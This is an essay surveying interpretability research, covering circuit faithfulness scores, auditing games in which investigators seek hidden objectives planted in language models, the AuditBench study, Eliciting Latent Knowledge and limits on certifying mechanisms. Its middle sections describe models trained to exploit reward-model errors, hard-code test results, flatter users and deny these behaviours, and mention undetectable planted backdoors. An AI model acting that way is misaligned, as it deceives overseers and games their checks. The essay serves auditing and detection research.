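Nobody knows the true circuits of large language models, so researchers usually measure faithfulness. They replace the signals outside a circuit and measure how closely the circuit still reproduces the model's behaviour. Current methods do very well by this standard. On one of the MIB benchmark's measures, 0 means that circuits of various sizes give the right answer the same advantage as the full model does, and random circuits score around 0.7. The best methods score 0.03 or less on completing sentences about two people and on arithmetic, but a worse 0.18 on a set of harder school science questions.

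*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on MIB, in which three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. Some improved on earlier results. For example, the best gradient-based score for GPT-2 on sentences about two people fell from 0.03 to 0.02 (lower is better). But none of the new methods has a reported score on the transformer with the known circuit, so it is unclear whether they are better at finding the true circuit.

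A worse circuit can also score higher on faithfulness. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits that automatic methods had found in pretrained language models. They checked which circuit in each pair more often gave the model's own answers on new prompts (or, in one task, more often gave a correct answer). The usual faithfulness score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Most of these mistakes were small, with an average loss of one or two percentage points. The losses were much larger when the score was based on replacing signals from outside the circuit with zeros. Among altered versions of a published circuit for comparing years, that score ranked the worse one higher 53.4% of the time, and the loss averaged 25.5 points.

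Geng and colleagues argue that the replacement signals disturb the circuit under test, because it still receives some input from outside. A circuit that works well with unusual input can therefore score higher than one that better reproduces the model's normal behavior. They took 100 pairs of circuits that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the model's original signals. The better circuit then scored higher in 96 of the pairs.

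However, the circuit that best reproduces a network's answers can differ from the one the network was built around. On nine of the ten InterpBench tasks in the study, circuits found with integrated gradients matched the network's answers on new inputs slightly more often than the reference circuit of the same size did. On one task the averages were 100% and 97.8%. The reference circuits may score lower because they include every connection leaving each of their components, useful or not.

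Published language-model circuits are also an unreliable standard for judging these methods. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites two 2024 studies in which many of these circuits failed strict tests of whether they were necessary and sufficient for the behaviour they were meant to explain.

### Finding a single step

Finding where a model holds one particular value is sometimes easier. MIB tests this with interchange interventions. For example, adding 17 and 25 by the school method requires carrying a 1, but adding 30 and 47 does not. If some part of a model records whether to carry, then copying that part from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32.

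The methods rarely find what is there. Their best score for the carry in any layer was 44% for Gemma-2, which has 2 billion weights, and 65% for Llama-3.1, which has 8 billion. They do much better on multiple-choice questions. For Llama-3.1, distributed alignment search located the position of the right answer with 91% accuracy in the best layer and the answer's letter with 100%.

A low score for the carry could mean that the methods are weak or that the models don't carry when they add. The second is plausible, since Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition graph showed no sign of carrying. Telling the two apart would require testing the methods on a model known to carry.

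Methods that use the candidate algorithm's predictions to construct features beat those that don't. Sparse autoencoder features were no better for this purpose than the model's individual activations. The competition entries used nonlinear maps to raise the average score for locating a city's continent in Llama-3.1 from 75% to 84%. Arad and colleagues warn that such maps may find variables that the model doesn't have. A more complicated map did no better than a simple one on this task, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't rule out the problem.

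### Four teams and a hidden objective

A different kind of test checks whether people can discover something about a model when nobody tells them what to look for. In 2025, Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a particular objective and gave it to four teams who knew neither the objective nor how the model had been trained.

The model's objective was to get high scores from reward models, the networks that rate a language model's answers during training, even by exploiting their mistakes. For example, it had learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Three of the four teams found the objective, a result also described in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

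The successful teams had the weights and the training data. They used sparse autoencoders, searched the data, and prompted the model in unusual ways, such as making it write the user's side of a conversation. The fourth team could only prompt the model. It lacked the training data as well as the weights, so its failure doesn't show that looking inside the model was necessary. The training data included documents about the reward models' supposed biases, so a team could learn a lot by reading them. Still, the teams' success is better evidence for the methods than a faithfulness score, since they could easily have given a wrong answer or none.

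### Fifty-six more models

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

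The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation. With ordinary conversation alone, one of its guesses was right 35.5% of the time. The most helpful tool, which needs no access to activations, raised this to 58.0%. It used another language model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text.

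Tools that used activations helped only with some models. Half of the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and the other half from example conversations. When models had the milder training against admitting the behaviour, the tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on those that had learned from documents, but made almost no difference on those that had learned from conversations. When models had the stronger training, the tools made the agent slightly worse on both kinds. A tool that pushed activations in an "honest" direction lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, mainly because models often reported faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

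Sparse autoencoders were of little use overall, but they sometimes gave the agent a useful lead. In one of the models trained to be sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific laws came up, the agent noticed the scepticism in only 1 of 16 investigations using conversation alone. It succeeded in 8 when it was also shown features that seemed to concern AI governance and criticism of government. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. There were features for the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent asked about puzzles in general and missed the behaviour. The success rate therefore depends partly on the investigator's skill, and a stronger investigator might make better use of the same evidence.

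Most of these behaviours are input-output facts that anyone can check by sending the right prompt, but it is hard to think of that prompt. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this in conversation, and tools that used activations didn't help. When a tool made the model write its users' messages, some of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic. This gave the agent the idea of checking how the model treated people from different companies, and it then found the behaviour in 14 of 16 investigations.

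Models used to test these methods do not always have the behaviours they are documented to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) first checked 13 models from AuditBench for their documented behaviours. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an ordinary Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed. The method under test worked on all seven. Without the check, some of the other six might have counted as failures of the method, even though the behaviour was hardly there to find.

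A bigger worry is that planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find, because training on a narrow set of examples leaves traces in a model's activations that are often easy to read. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tests some tools both on a model's activations and on the difference between those activations and the original version's. Comparing the two versions is most useful when a single short round of training produced the behaviour, and much less useful when the behaviour developed gradually over the whole of training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with natural ones.

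### Features in random networks

In 2009, Craig Bennett and others put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis showed apparent activity in its brain. A scan measures thousands of points, and if each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of looking active by accident, a few of them usually will. Once the researchers corrected for the number of points, the activity disappeared.

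In 2025, Thomas Heap and others trained sparse autoencoders, an interpretability method, on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature from passages that activated it, then tested how well the description predicted which other passages would activate it. In many cases, the average scores were similar for trained and random models, so a feature can look interpretable even when the network has learned nothing.

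Unlike the dead salmon, a random network processes its input. Each token starts as a different list of random numbers, and some trace of it survives through the layers, so a feature that is active only on the word "horse" carries information about that word. Text also contains only a few of the possible tokens at a time, which is the kind of pattern sparse autoencoders are designed to find. The feature may therefore support a true but trivial claim about the activations, but it doesn't show that training produced it or that the network does anything useful with it.

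There are also measures on which trained and random networks differ. Heap and others looked at how varied the tokens are that activate a feature, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's activations that fall on token i. A feature that is active only on "horse" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight different words has an entropy of 3 bits. Features in random networks tended to stick to single tokens, while those in the later layers of trained networks covered more varied ones. A high entropy isn't enough by itself, since a feature that is active at random would have one too. But if people can also give an accurate description of such a feature, it is less likely to be just an echo of the input.

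The Othello probes passed this kind of test, because they did much worse on an untrained network. The flexible alignment maps failed it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by the group that studied XOR networks, argues that researchers should treat explanations as statistical estimates, stating how uncertain each one is and testing it against a specific alternative, or null hypothesis. If only 5 of 1,000 random circuits of the same size score as high as a proposed circuit, chance is an unlikely explanation for its score. The result would be less impressive if most circuits with the same components wired differently also scored that high. A null test therefore rules out only the alternative the researcher chose, and random weights are often too easy to beat.

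### Why not ask the model?

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, explained why it is hard to train a model to report what it has learned. They called this problem Eliciting Latent Knowledge.

In their example, a network called the predictor forecasts what a camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. The predictor's activations may encode that a thief has taken the diamond even if the camera will show nothing wrong. A second network, the reporter, reads those activations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases where they think they know the answer.

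| What happens | Camera shows | People believe the diamond is there | Reporter that translates the predictor's state | Reporter that imitates people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it openly | empty stand | no | no | no |
| A thief takes it and puts a photograph in front of the camera | diamond | yes | no | yes |

A reporter that translates and one that imitates people fit the first two cases equally well. Only the third case distinguishes them, and adding it to the training data would favour the imitator, because people would label it "yes" and penalise the translator for its correct answer. This is like the two networks for addition that agree on every sum up to 1,000, except that here nobody can supply the correct answer for the cases that would tell the two reporters apart.

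Favouring the simpler reporter may not help, because if the predictor represents the vault in very unfamiliar terms, translating its states could be more complicated than imitating a person. Favouring the reporter that needs less computation faces a similar objection. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many such proposals, and for each they could describe a possible case in which it would fail. They were looking for a method that would work even in the worst case, so these failures don't show that training usually produces a reporter that imitates people.

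Experiments give some grounds for optimism. In 2023, Alex Mallen and others trained language models to make systematic errors whenever a certain name appeared in the prompt. Linear probes on the middle layers could usually still recover the right answer. But the researchers knew the answers to all their questions, while the original problem is about questions whose answers nobody knows.

### Models that explain themselves

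A model that hasn't been trained to explain its own computations can explain them wrongly. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, wrongly said that it added numbers by carrying the 1. Belinda Li and others tried to improve such explanations in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). They used existing interpretability methods to produce tens of thousands of examples, then trained language models to describe what a feature stands for, how changing the activations would affect the output, and which parts of the input affected the output.

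The trained models did better than simple baselines on questions that weren't in their training data. A model was also generally better at explaining itself than another model was at explaining it, even if the other model was more capable. This suggests that a model has some useful access to its own internal states that other models lack. It may only mean that a model can more easily read activations in its own format, but that would still be useful.

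The correct answers in this experiment came from other interpretability methods, so a model that learned them perfectly would learn their mistakes too. It could produce explanations with much less computation than the original methods, but its agreement with them wouldn't be independent evidence. It is also unclear how it would respond to a question that the original methods can't answer, the same difficulty as in the vault.

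AuditBench is a better test in this respect, because its correct answers don't come from interpretability methods. One of its tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle helped the agent detect the scepticism about AI regulation in 14 of 16 investigations, compared with 8 for sparse autoencoders, and it beat ordinary conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Overall, though, it did worse than tools that only sent the model more varied prompts.

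### Which facts do the methods recover?

The methods are most reliable when the question is narrow and researchers can state in advance what an intervention should do. They can often show that a component affects a behaviour, or find where a model holds the position of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. They are much less reliable at finding a complete mechanism. They miss true connections even in tiny networks, and the usual scores can't show how much they miss in large ones.

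Claims about what a network represents depend even more on the test. With a good control, a probe can show that activations carry information about a chosen property. Establishing what an unlabelled feature stands for is much harder, because one can find a readable description even for features of random networks.

Unexpected behaviours are harder to find than to confirm. A feature that leads researchers to the right prompt can be useful even if its label is wrong, because they can run the prompt and see whether the behaviour occurs. They have no comparable check for a claim about what a model has worked out on a question that people can't answer.

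## What makes an unrecognised fact discoverable?

People can usually confirm an unexpected behaviour once they think of the right prompt, but other facts about a network may stay unknown however long anyone looks. Whether such a fact counts as discoverable depends on what discovery requires. It might be enough that somebody could understand the fact, or that it follows from the weights. A stricter standard requires that somebody could work it out with the time and computers they have. An even stricter one requires that a finite experiment could establish it with a known risk of error.

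### Could somebody understand it?

Popper thinks that theories and arguments exist apart from anyone's mind, in what he calls World 3. For a book to belong there, he requires only that somebody could, in principle, grasp or decipher it. The reader doesn't have to be human. Popper imagines that our species has died out and that visitors from space, or animals that have since become civilised, find unread logarithm tables and decipher them.

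Almost any fact about a network is discoverable by this standard. For example, everyone can understand that a network outputs 7 for a certain input. A mechanism whose shortest description fills a billion pages is also discoverable, as long as some possible reader has a good enough memory to take it in. Examples of undiscoverable facts are hard to give, because anyone who described one would have to understand it.

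Researchers need to know what *they* could understand, so the standard is more useful if it specifies the reader. Popper, discussing a nesting box in his garden, says it is an objective question whether a box is adequate, even if no bird ever uses it. But the answer depends on the bird, because a box that is adequate for a blue tit is too small for an owl. In the same way, it can be an objective question whether an explanation of a network is short enough for a human reader, and the answer may be different for a reader with a better memory.

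### Can every truth be known?

A fact can be understandable even if nobody could come to know it. The logician Frederic Fitch published a short argument in 1963 that shows this. He credited it to an anonymous referee, whom historians later identified as Alonzo Church. The argument shows that if every truth *can* be known, then every truth *is* known by somebody at some time.

Let p be the statement that the network outputs 7 on this input, and let Kp mean that somebody at some time knows that p. The symbol ◇ means "it is possible that".

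1. Suppose somebody knows that the network outputs 7 on this input and nobody ever knows it. In symbols, K(p ∧ ¬Kp).
2. Anyone who knows two things together knows each of them, so this person knows that the network outputs 7. That gives Kp.
3. The person also knows that nobody ever knows it. People can only know what is true, so nobody ever knows it. That gives ¬Kp.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so the supposition is impossible: ¬◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp).
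5. If every truth can be known, a statement that can't be known isn't true. So it isn't true that the network outputs 7 and nobody ever knows it: ¬(p ∧ ¬Kp).
6. Therefore, if the network outputs 7 on this input, somebody at some time knows it: p → Kp.

The argument works for any truth p, so its conclusion applies to every truth. That conclusion is clearly false for language models. People will run any given model on only a tiny share of its possible inputs before they delete it, and nobody will ever know its outputs for the rest. So some truths can't be known.

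Philosophers who link truth to knowability usually respond by restricting the principle that every truth can be known. In 1997, Neil Tennant proposed that it should cover only statements that somebody could know without contradiction. This includes "The network outputs 7 on this input" but not the same statement with "and nobody ever knows it" added. Critics complain that the restriction excludes the troublesome statements just because they are troublesome. Michael Dummett suggested in 2001 that only basic statements have to be knowable, and that the truth of complex statements depends on the truth of their parts. This is better motivated, but it needs an account of which statements are basic. A statement of a network's output on one input is a good candidate.

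Timothy Williamson pointed out in 1982 that an intuitionist can also accept step 5 and reject step 6, because intuitionist logic doesn't allow the inference from "it is false that nobody ever knows" to "somebody knows". But step 5 is already hard to believe about a language model, because it rules out any input whose output nobody ever learns.

The argument gives little reason to doubt that we can discover facts about networks. Anyone can run the network on the input and see the 7, though it would then be false that nobody ever knows it. The argument doesn't refute Popper either, because he asks only that somebody could understand a content, and the statement in step 1 is easy to understand.

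### Having the weights without knowing what follows

Under a stricter standard, a fact is discoverable only if it follows from the weights, the architecture and the rounding rules. All input-output facts meet this standard, including general ones such as the symmetry of the absolute-value network. Facts about the effect of any intervention on the activations also meet it, because arithmetic determines them. Whether an algorithm matches a network is discoverable too, provided someone has specified which alignment maps to allow.

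Most content facts fail, because they also depend on the texts the network receives. The claim that nobody will ever know a certain output also fails, because it depends on what people do.

According to the standard logic of knowledge, anyone who knew the weights would already know everything that follows from them. Jaakko Hintikka developed this logic in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), in which a person knows whatever is true in every possibility they can't rule out. Suppose someone knows the four weights of the absolute-value network are 1, −1, 1 and 1. Every remaining possibility has those weights, and the network is symmetric in all of them, because arithmetic is the same in every possibility. So this person knows the network is symmetric, even if the thought has never occurred to them. By the same reasoning, someone who had memorised a language model's weights would know what it would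 output for every prompt.

Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. Hintikka's defence was that his logic describes which positions a person can defend, not what they have thought of. Someone who knows the four weights but denies the symmetry holds an indefensible position, because a critic can change their mind without giving them new information. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the logic a theory of what people could derive, not of what they have found out.

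Popper objected to such logics for a different reason. In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, he calls them irrelevant as theories of scientific knowledge, because he thinks scientific knowledge doesn't consist of anybody's states of mind. He exempts logicians who admit they aren't aiming at such a theory. Hintikka's ideal knower is still useful for thinking about networks, because real people could in principle work out everything it knows that they don't.

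The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks the logic leaves out the difficulty of computing. One of his examples, from *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), concerns the largest prime known at the time, 2^43,112,609 − 1. "The next prime after that one" also picks out exactly one number, and a mechanical procedure exists for finding it. Yet nobody would have said they knew this number, because nobody had a practical way to produce its digits.

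Descriptions of a network's behaviour also differ in how long it takes to find what they describe. "The word that the model gives the highest score after this prompt" picks out one word, which a computer can find in a moment. "The first ten-token prompt, in alphabetical order, after which the model gives the highest score to *horse*" picks out at most one prompt, but finding it could take longer than the age of the universe.

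The number of steps needed to derive a fact has to affect whether people already know it, even when each step is easy. Each multiplication inside a network is easy, and a long enough chain of easy steps leads to every output. If people knew whatever followed from their knowledge by one easy step, they would already know every output.

### Facts that follow but are too hard to find

Suppose someone builds a network with a number N stored in its weights. The network takes two whole numbers greater than 1 and outputs 1 if their product is N, and 0 otherwise. If N is 3,233, a few dozen divisions show that it outputs 1 only for 53 and 61, in either order.

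Now suppose N is the product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each. The weights still determine which inputs give 1, but nobody knows a practical way to find those inputs with an ordinary computer. In 2020, researchers factored a 250-digit product of two primes, which took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on one processor core. The difficulty increases steeply with the number of digits. Someone who tried trillions of random pairs on the 600-digit network would see only zeros and could reasonably conclude that it always outputs 0.

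Once someone gives the right pair, though, anyone can check it almost at once. So a fact can be easy to confirm and practically impossible to find. Whether it is impossible to find also depends on who is looking and when. The person who chose the primes may still have them. Nobody has proved that factoring must be slow, and Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could factor numbers quickly.

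Cryptographers have shown that, on standard assumptions, someone can plant behaviour in certain networks that no efficient test will detect. This doesn't settle whether the mechanism of an ordinary trained network is hard to find, because nobody hid it on purpose.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied this question for networks with the same basic design as the absolute-value network. They turned the aims of circuit research into precise problems, such as finding the smallest set of units that still gives the network's output. Many of these problems are intractable, meaning that, on a standard assumption in computer science, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. Finding an approximate answer is often intractable too. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023),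 in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, had already argued that the task would remain hard even if researchers removed every other obstacle.

Much circuit research relies on what Adolfi and colleagues call the circuit hypothesis, that networks may carry out their abilities with small circuits. Small circuits make the search easier. A network with 100 units has about 10^30 possible circuits, but only 166,750 with at most three units. However, a network with ten times as many units has about 1,000 times as many circuits of up to three units, and about a million times as many of up to six. Adolfi and colleagues prove, again on standard assumptions, that for many of their problems there is no method whose running time avoids this kind of growth.

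### What the hardness proofs leave open

These worst-case proofs show that any efficient method must fail on some networks, but those may be strange networks that training never produces. Engineers often solve large problems that are intractable in the worst case, such as checking the design of a computer chip. Adolfi and colleagues show that researchers can translate some of their problems into ones that already have good heuristics.

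Factoring is roughly the opposite case. Most experts doubt that its worst case is as hard as that of the hardest circuit problems, but typical products of two large primes seem very hard to factor, which is why cryptographers use them. Nobody knows whether a typical trained network is more like a chip design or one of those products.

Researchers can also settle for a circuit that may not be the smallest. They can remove units one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit gives the right output and contains at least one unit whose removal would change it. This takes at most one test per unit, although a much smaller circuit may exist elsewhere in the network. Adolfi and colleagues prove that several less demanding problems of this kind are tractable. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* presents methods that prove a circuit agrees with the full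 network over a whole region of inputs. These methods also shorten the search by allowing larger circuits.

The facts that are feasible to discover include any single output, the effect of any single intervention, and whether a given circuit works on a given set of inputs. Claims about all inputs or all circuits are much harder to establish, unless someone finds a short argument that covers them, as with the symmetry of the absolute-value network.

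### What if there is no shorter account?

A fast search for the mechanism won't help if the mechanism has no short description. Stephen Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), argues that this is the normal case. He calls a process computationally irreducible if the quickest way to find out what it does is to go through its steps. In his view, training picks out, from an enormous variety of complicated computations, one that happens to give the right results, rather than building an orderly mechanism. He compares a trained network to a wall built by fitting together whatever stones were lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is which stones were available.

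Wolfram's evidence comes from very simple systems. One is a row of cells, each in one of three colours. A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in 27 ways, so a rule has 27 entries, each giving the next colour for one combination. Wolfram wanted a rule that makes a pattern grow from a single coloured cell and die out after exactly 40 steps. He started with a rule that does nothing, changed one entry at a time at random, and discarded changes that took the lifetime further from 40. He found many successful rules this way, but couldn't recognise a method of counting to 40 in any of them.

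In another system, each cell at each step can follow either of two rules, and the pattern has to last exactly 50 steps. Wolfram could construct a simple solution by using the second rule at a single well-chosen place. Random changes usually produced complicated solutions instead.

These results show that a search can succeed without finding a simple solution that exists. They are weaker evidence that the complicated solutions have no shorter explanation, because Wolfram judges this largely from pictures of the computations. It wasn't obvious that the modular-addition network used trigonometry either, until researchers took a Fourier transform of its weights. That network's training also included weight decay, which favoured the general algorithm over memorised answers, whereas Wolfram's random changes had no such bias.

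Proving that a large network has no shorter description would be very hard. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that any consistent system of axioms can prove such claims only up to some fixed length, although nearly all long lists of digits have no description much shorter than themselves. So if people fail to find a short description of a network, there may be none, or they may not have looked in the right way.

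Wolfram says that every irreducible process still contains "pockets of computational reducibility", regularities that people can describe briefly. For example, the gas laws hold even though nobody can follow the molecules. But he doubts that the regularities in neural networks will have much to do with how the networks process information.

Simon and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that the complexity of deep learning hides regularities that a mathematical theory can capture, such as the simple laws by which a model's loss falls as its size and training data increase. They also mention a widespread belief that training favours simple functions, although researchers have made this precise only in special settings. If this belief is right, it is misleading to picture training, as Wolfram does, as picking up whatever stones are lying around.

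The two views conflict less than they seem to. Simon and colleagues expect a theory mostly about averages, such as the loss, and largely leave the internal mechanisms of particular networks to interpretability research. Wolfram accepts that large systems produce smooth training curves. People might be able to predict how good a model will be before training it, but explain its answers only by repeating the whole calculation.

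### The price of a claim

Even when a fact follows from the weights, researchers usually have to rely on experiments, because they can't run a language model on every input. In the preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) work out which claims about a mechanism a finite experiment can establish, and how many trials that takes.

Here, a certificate is a rule for deciding when to stop an experiment and assert a claim. If the claim is false, the probability of ever asserting it must be at most α, whatever the true mechanism is and however long the experiment runs. α is often set to 0.05.

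The number of trials depends on how easily one could confuse the true mechanism with one that would make the claim false. For one kind of trial, the average evidence against such a rival is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

where P(x) is the probability of result x under the true mechanism and Q(x) is its probability under the rival. If researchers can choose between several kinds of trial, they can spend more of their effort on the informative ones. The information distance is the average evidence per trial against the rival that is hardest to rule out, when researchers divide their trials in the best way:

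D* = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ‖Qₐ) ]

Here wₐ is the share of trials of kind a, and θ′ is any rival mechanism, with results distributed as Qₐ. (Strictly, the minimum may be a limit that no single rival reaches.) He and colleagues prove that a certificate that is sure to assert the claim when it is true needs, on average, at least

ln(1/α) / D*

trials. They also describe a certificate whose cost approaches this limit as α gets smaller.

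Suppose that swapping the activations of certain units changes a network's answer as predicted 90% of the time, and the claim is that the rate is above 60%. The nearest rate that would make the claim false is 0.6, so

D* = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226

The unit is the nat, which is like the bit but uses natural logarithms. With α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is about 3.00, so the experiment needs at least 3.00/0.226 ≈ 13 trials on average.

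Each success is 1.5 times as likely at a rate of 0.9 as at a rate of 0.6, and each failure is a quarter as likely. After 12 successes and one failure, the results are about 32 times as likely at the higher rate (1.5^12/4), which is more than the factor of 20 that α = 0.05 requires.

If the claim is more ambitious, the cost rises quickly:

| Claim, when the true rate is 90% | D* in nats | Least average number of trials |
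|---|---|---|
| Rate above 60% | 0.226 | 13 |
| Rate above 85% | 0.0109 | 275 |
| Rate above 89% | 0.000525 | 5,700 |

He and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. They tested how five versions of GPT-2 small, trained in the same way from different random starting weights, completed sentences about two people. In each version, swapping the outputs of two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, was enough to change the answer more than 90% of the time. The number of trials needed to certify this varied widely, even though the claim was true of every version and always involved two heads. It was typically 391 for a version whose best pair succeeded 97.5% of the time and 72,728 for one whose best pair succeeded 90.5% of the time.

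### When no amount of testing is enough

If D* is zero, a true claim has rivals that the available trials can't distinguish from it, or can distinguish only by an arbitrarily small amount. The probability of certifying the claim is then at most α, however much data researchers collect.

He and colleagues describe two small, noisy networks with the same input-output behaviour. One is a chain of two links, each of which copies the signal correctly with probability 0.697. The output is right if both links are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.697² + 0.303² ≈ 0.578. In the other network, each of four units reads the other three and reports whether an odd number of them are active. These units are right with probabilities 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. After two steps, the output matches the input whenever an even number of the relevant reports are wrong, which also has a probability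 of about 0.578.

The units form loops in the second network but not in the chain. He and colleagues measure this difference with integrated information, a quantity from a disputed theory of consciousness that is zero if cutting off part of a system removes none of the system's causal power. The looped network has 0.28 bits of integrated information and the chain has none. They use the quantity as a demanding test case and take no position on whether it measures consciousness. If researchers can only set the input and read the output two steps later, D* is zero for the claim that the looped network has any integrated information.

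Researchers can tell the networks apart by observing a single interior unit, which gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials. Observing all four units gives the same odds after about four trials. The outputs also differ if researchers read them after one step or three instead of two. The mechanism is therefore undiscoverable only to researchers who can see nothing but the outputs after two steps.

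The other way for D* to be zero matters more for hidden behaviours. Suppose a network never shows a certain behaviour. It takes about three million random inputs to certify that the behaviour occurs on fewer than one input in a million, because a network that showed it at exactly that rate would have about a 5% chance of not showing it in that many trials. But no number of random trials can certify that the behaviour *never* occurs, because a network with a low enough rate would almost always give the same results. Tests on random inputs could therefore certify that the factoring network hardly ever outputs 1, which is true, but would almost certainly miss the pair for which it does.

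This standard isn't simply stricter than the others. Testing a sample of inputs can't establish that the absolute-value network is symmetric for every number, but someone who looks at the weights can prove it in one line.

### Equal accuracy, different circuits

Networks also differ internally even when nobody designs them to. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to read a string of 0s and 1s and report after each digit whether the number of 1s so far was odd. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

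To find where a network stores the running answer, the researchers made interchange interventions, which replace some units' activations with those from a run on another input. For example, 101 contains an even number of 1s and 100 contains an odd number. If a network has read 101 and the units that store the answer are then given their activations from a run on 100, the network should continue as if the count so far were odd. The researchers tried every set of units in every network and recorded the size of the smallest set for which this worked more than 90% of the time. The smallest set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

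The exact sizes depend partly on the 90% threshold. In one network, the best set of three units rose past 90% during training, so the network's circuit size fell from four to three while its accuracy stayed at 100%. This drop doesn't require a large change inside the network. But the variation between networks shows that accuracy doesn't determine how many units carry the answer.

### Certifying claims about language models

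The recurrent networks were small enough for the researchers to check every set of units, but in larger models they had to search for candidates. He and colleagues tested seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights on multiple-choice questions, capital cities and sentences about two people. In each case, a search proposed small sets of attention heads, and a pilot experiment estimated how often swapping their outputs would change the answer. Before collecting new data, the researchers wrote down claims of the form "at most k heads are enough at this threshold" and how many trials they predicted each would need.

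Researchers tested 223 claims and certified 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 trials each. The number of trials was within the predicted range for 89% of the certified claims. There were up to 10^26 possible sets of the relevant sizes, so these results are also some evidence that the hardness proofs don't prevent people from finding useful circuits in practice.

The success rate of nearly 99% is mainly evidence that researchers can plan such experiments in advance and that the certificates don't miss many true claims. It doesn't mean that 99% of the claims people make about mechanisms are true, because the pilot had already selected claims that were likely to hold.

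Researchers more often measure each candidate on one batch of prompts and report whether any of them passes, but among many candidates, some will do well by luck. He and colleagues tried this in the GPT-2 models with claims that were false by half a percentage point. Using the usual method, they accepted the false claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Using the certificates, they accepted none in 3,600 attempts.

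Showing that no smaller circuit works takes much more computation, because it requires ruling out every smaller set. For pairs of heads, this took between 100,000 and about 300,000 trials per model. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the two kinds of claim together established the exact circuit size. One model with 1.5 billion weights needed exactly two heads to recall capital cities, while a smaller and a larger model from the same family each needed exactly three.

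### What a certificate takes for granted

The guarantee holds only if researchers fix the claim and its threshold in advance, exclude evidence collected before they proposed the candidate, and draw the prompts independently from a fixed source. The GPT-2 experiments built their prompts from 12 templates and 149 names, so a certificate doesn't cover sentences of a different form. The risk of error applies to each claim separately. If someone tested 223 false claims at α = 0.05, they could expect to certify up to about 11 of them.

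A certificate also depends on the definitions behind the claim. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out that the circuit researchers find depends on how they divide the network into parts, which parts they intervene on and how they measure success. He et al. swapped the outputs of whole attention heads at the last token. Someone who swapped smaller parts, or swapped them earlier in the sentence, could certify a different circuit in the same model. Finding a set of heads that works doesn't make the explanation identifiable, since other sets may work too.

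More seriously, the certificate establishes how often an intervention succeeds but doesn't show why. He and colleagues say that their method applies unchanged to learned subspaces and sparse features, because it requires only a record of successes and failures. But flexible alignment maps scored 100% even on untrained language models. After a few hundred trials, a certificate could correctly confirm a success rate above 99% for such a map, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the untrained model was using the algorithm.

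## Can people learn something new about the world from inside a network?

A certificate can establish that swapping the outputs of two attention heads changes a model's answers, but this is a fact about the model. Many researchers also hope to discover new facts about proteins, disease or chess by studying networks trained on proteins, blood samples or chess.

Hu and colleagues separate discoveries within a model from discoveries beyond it. For example, finding out that an image classifier recognised horses by a watermark was a discovery about the classifier, not about horses. According to Hu and colleagues, a mechanism inside a network is at first only a source of hypotheses about the outside world, because the network may work quite differently from whatever produced its training data. Testing such a hypothesis requires evidence from elsewhere, such as an experiment or a new dataset, preferably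 evidence that doesn't depend on the network at all.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained this with a law of force:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

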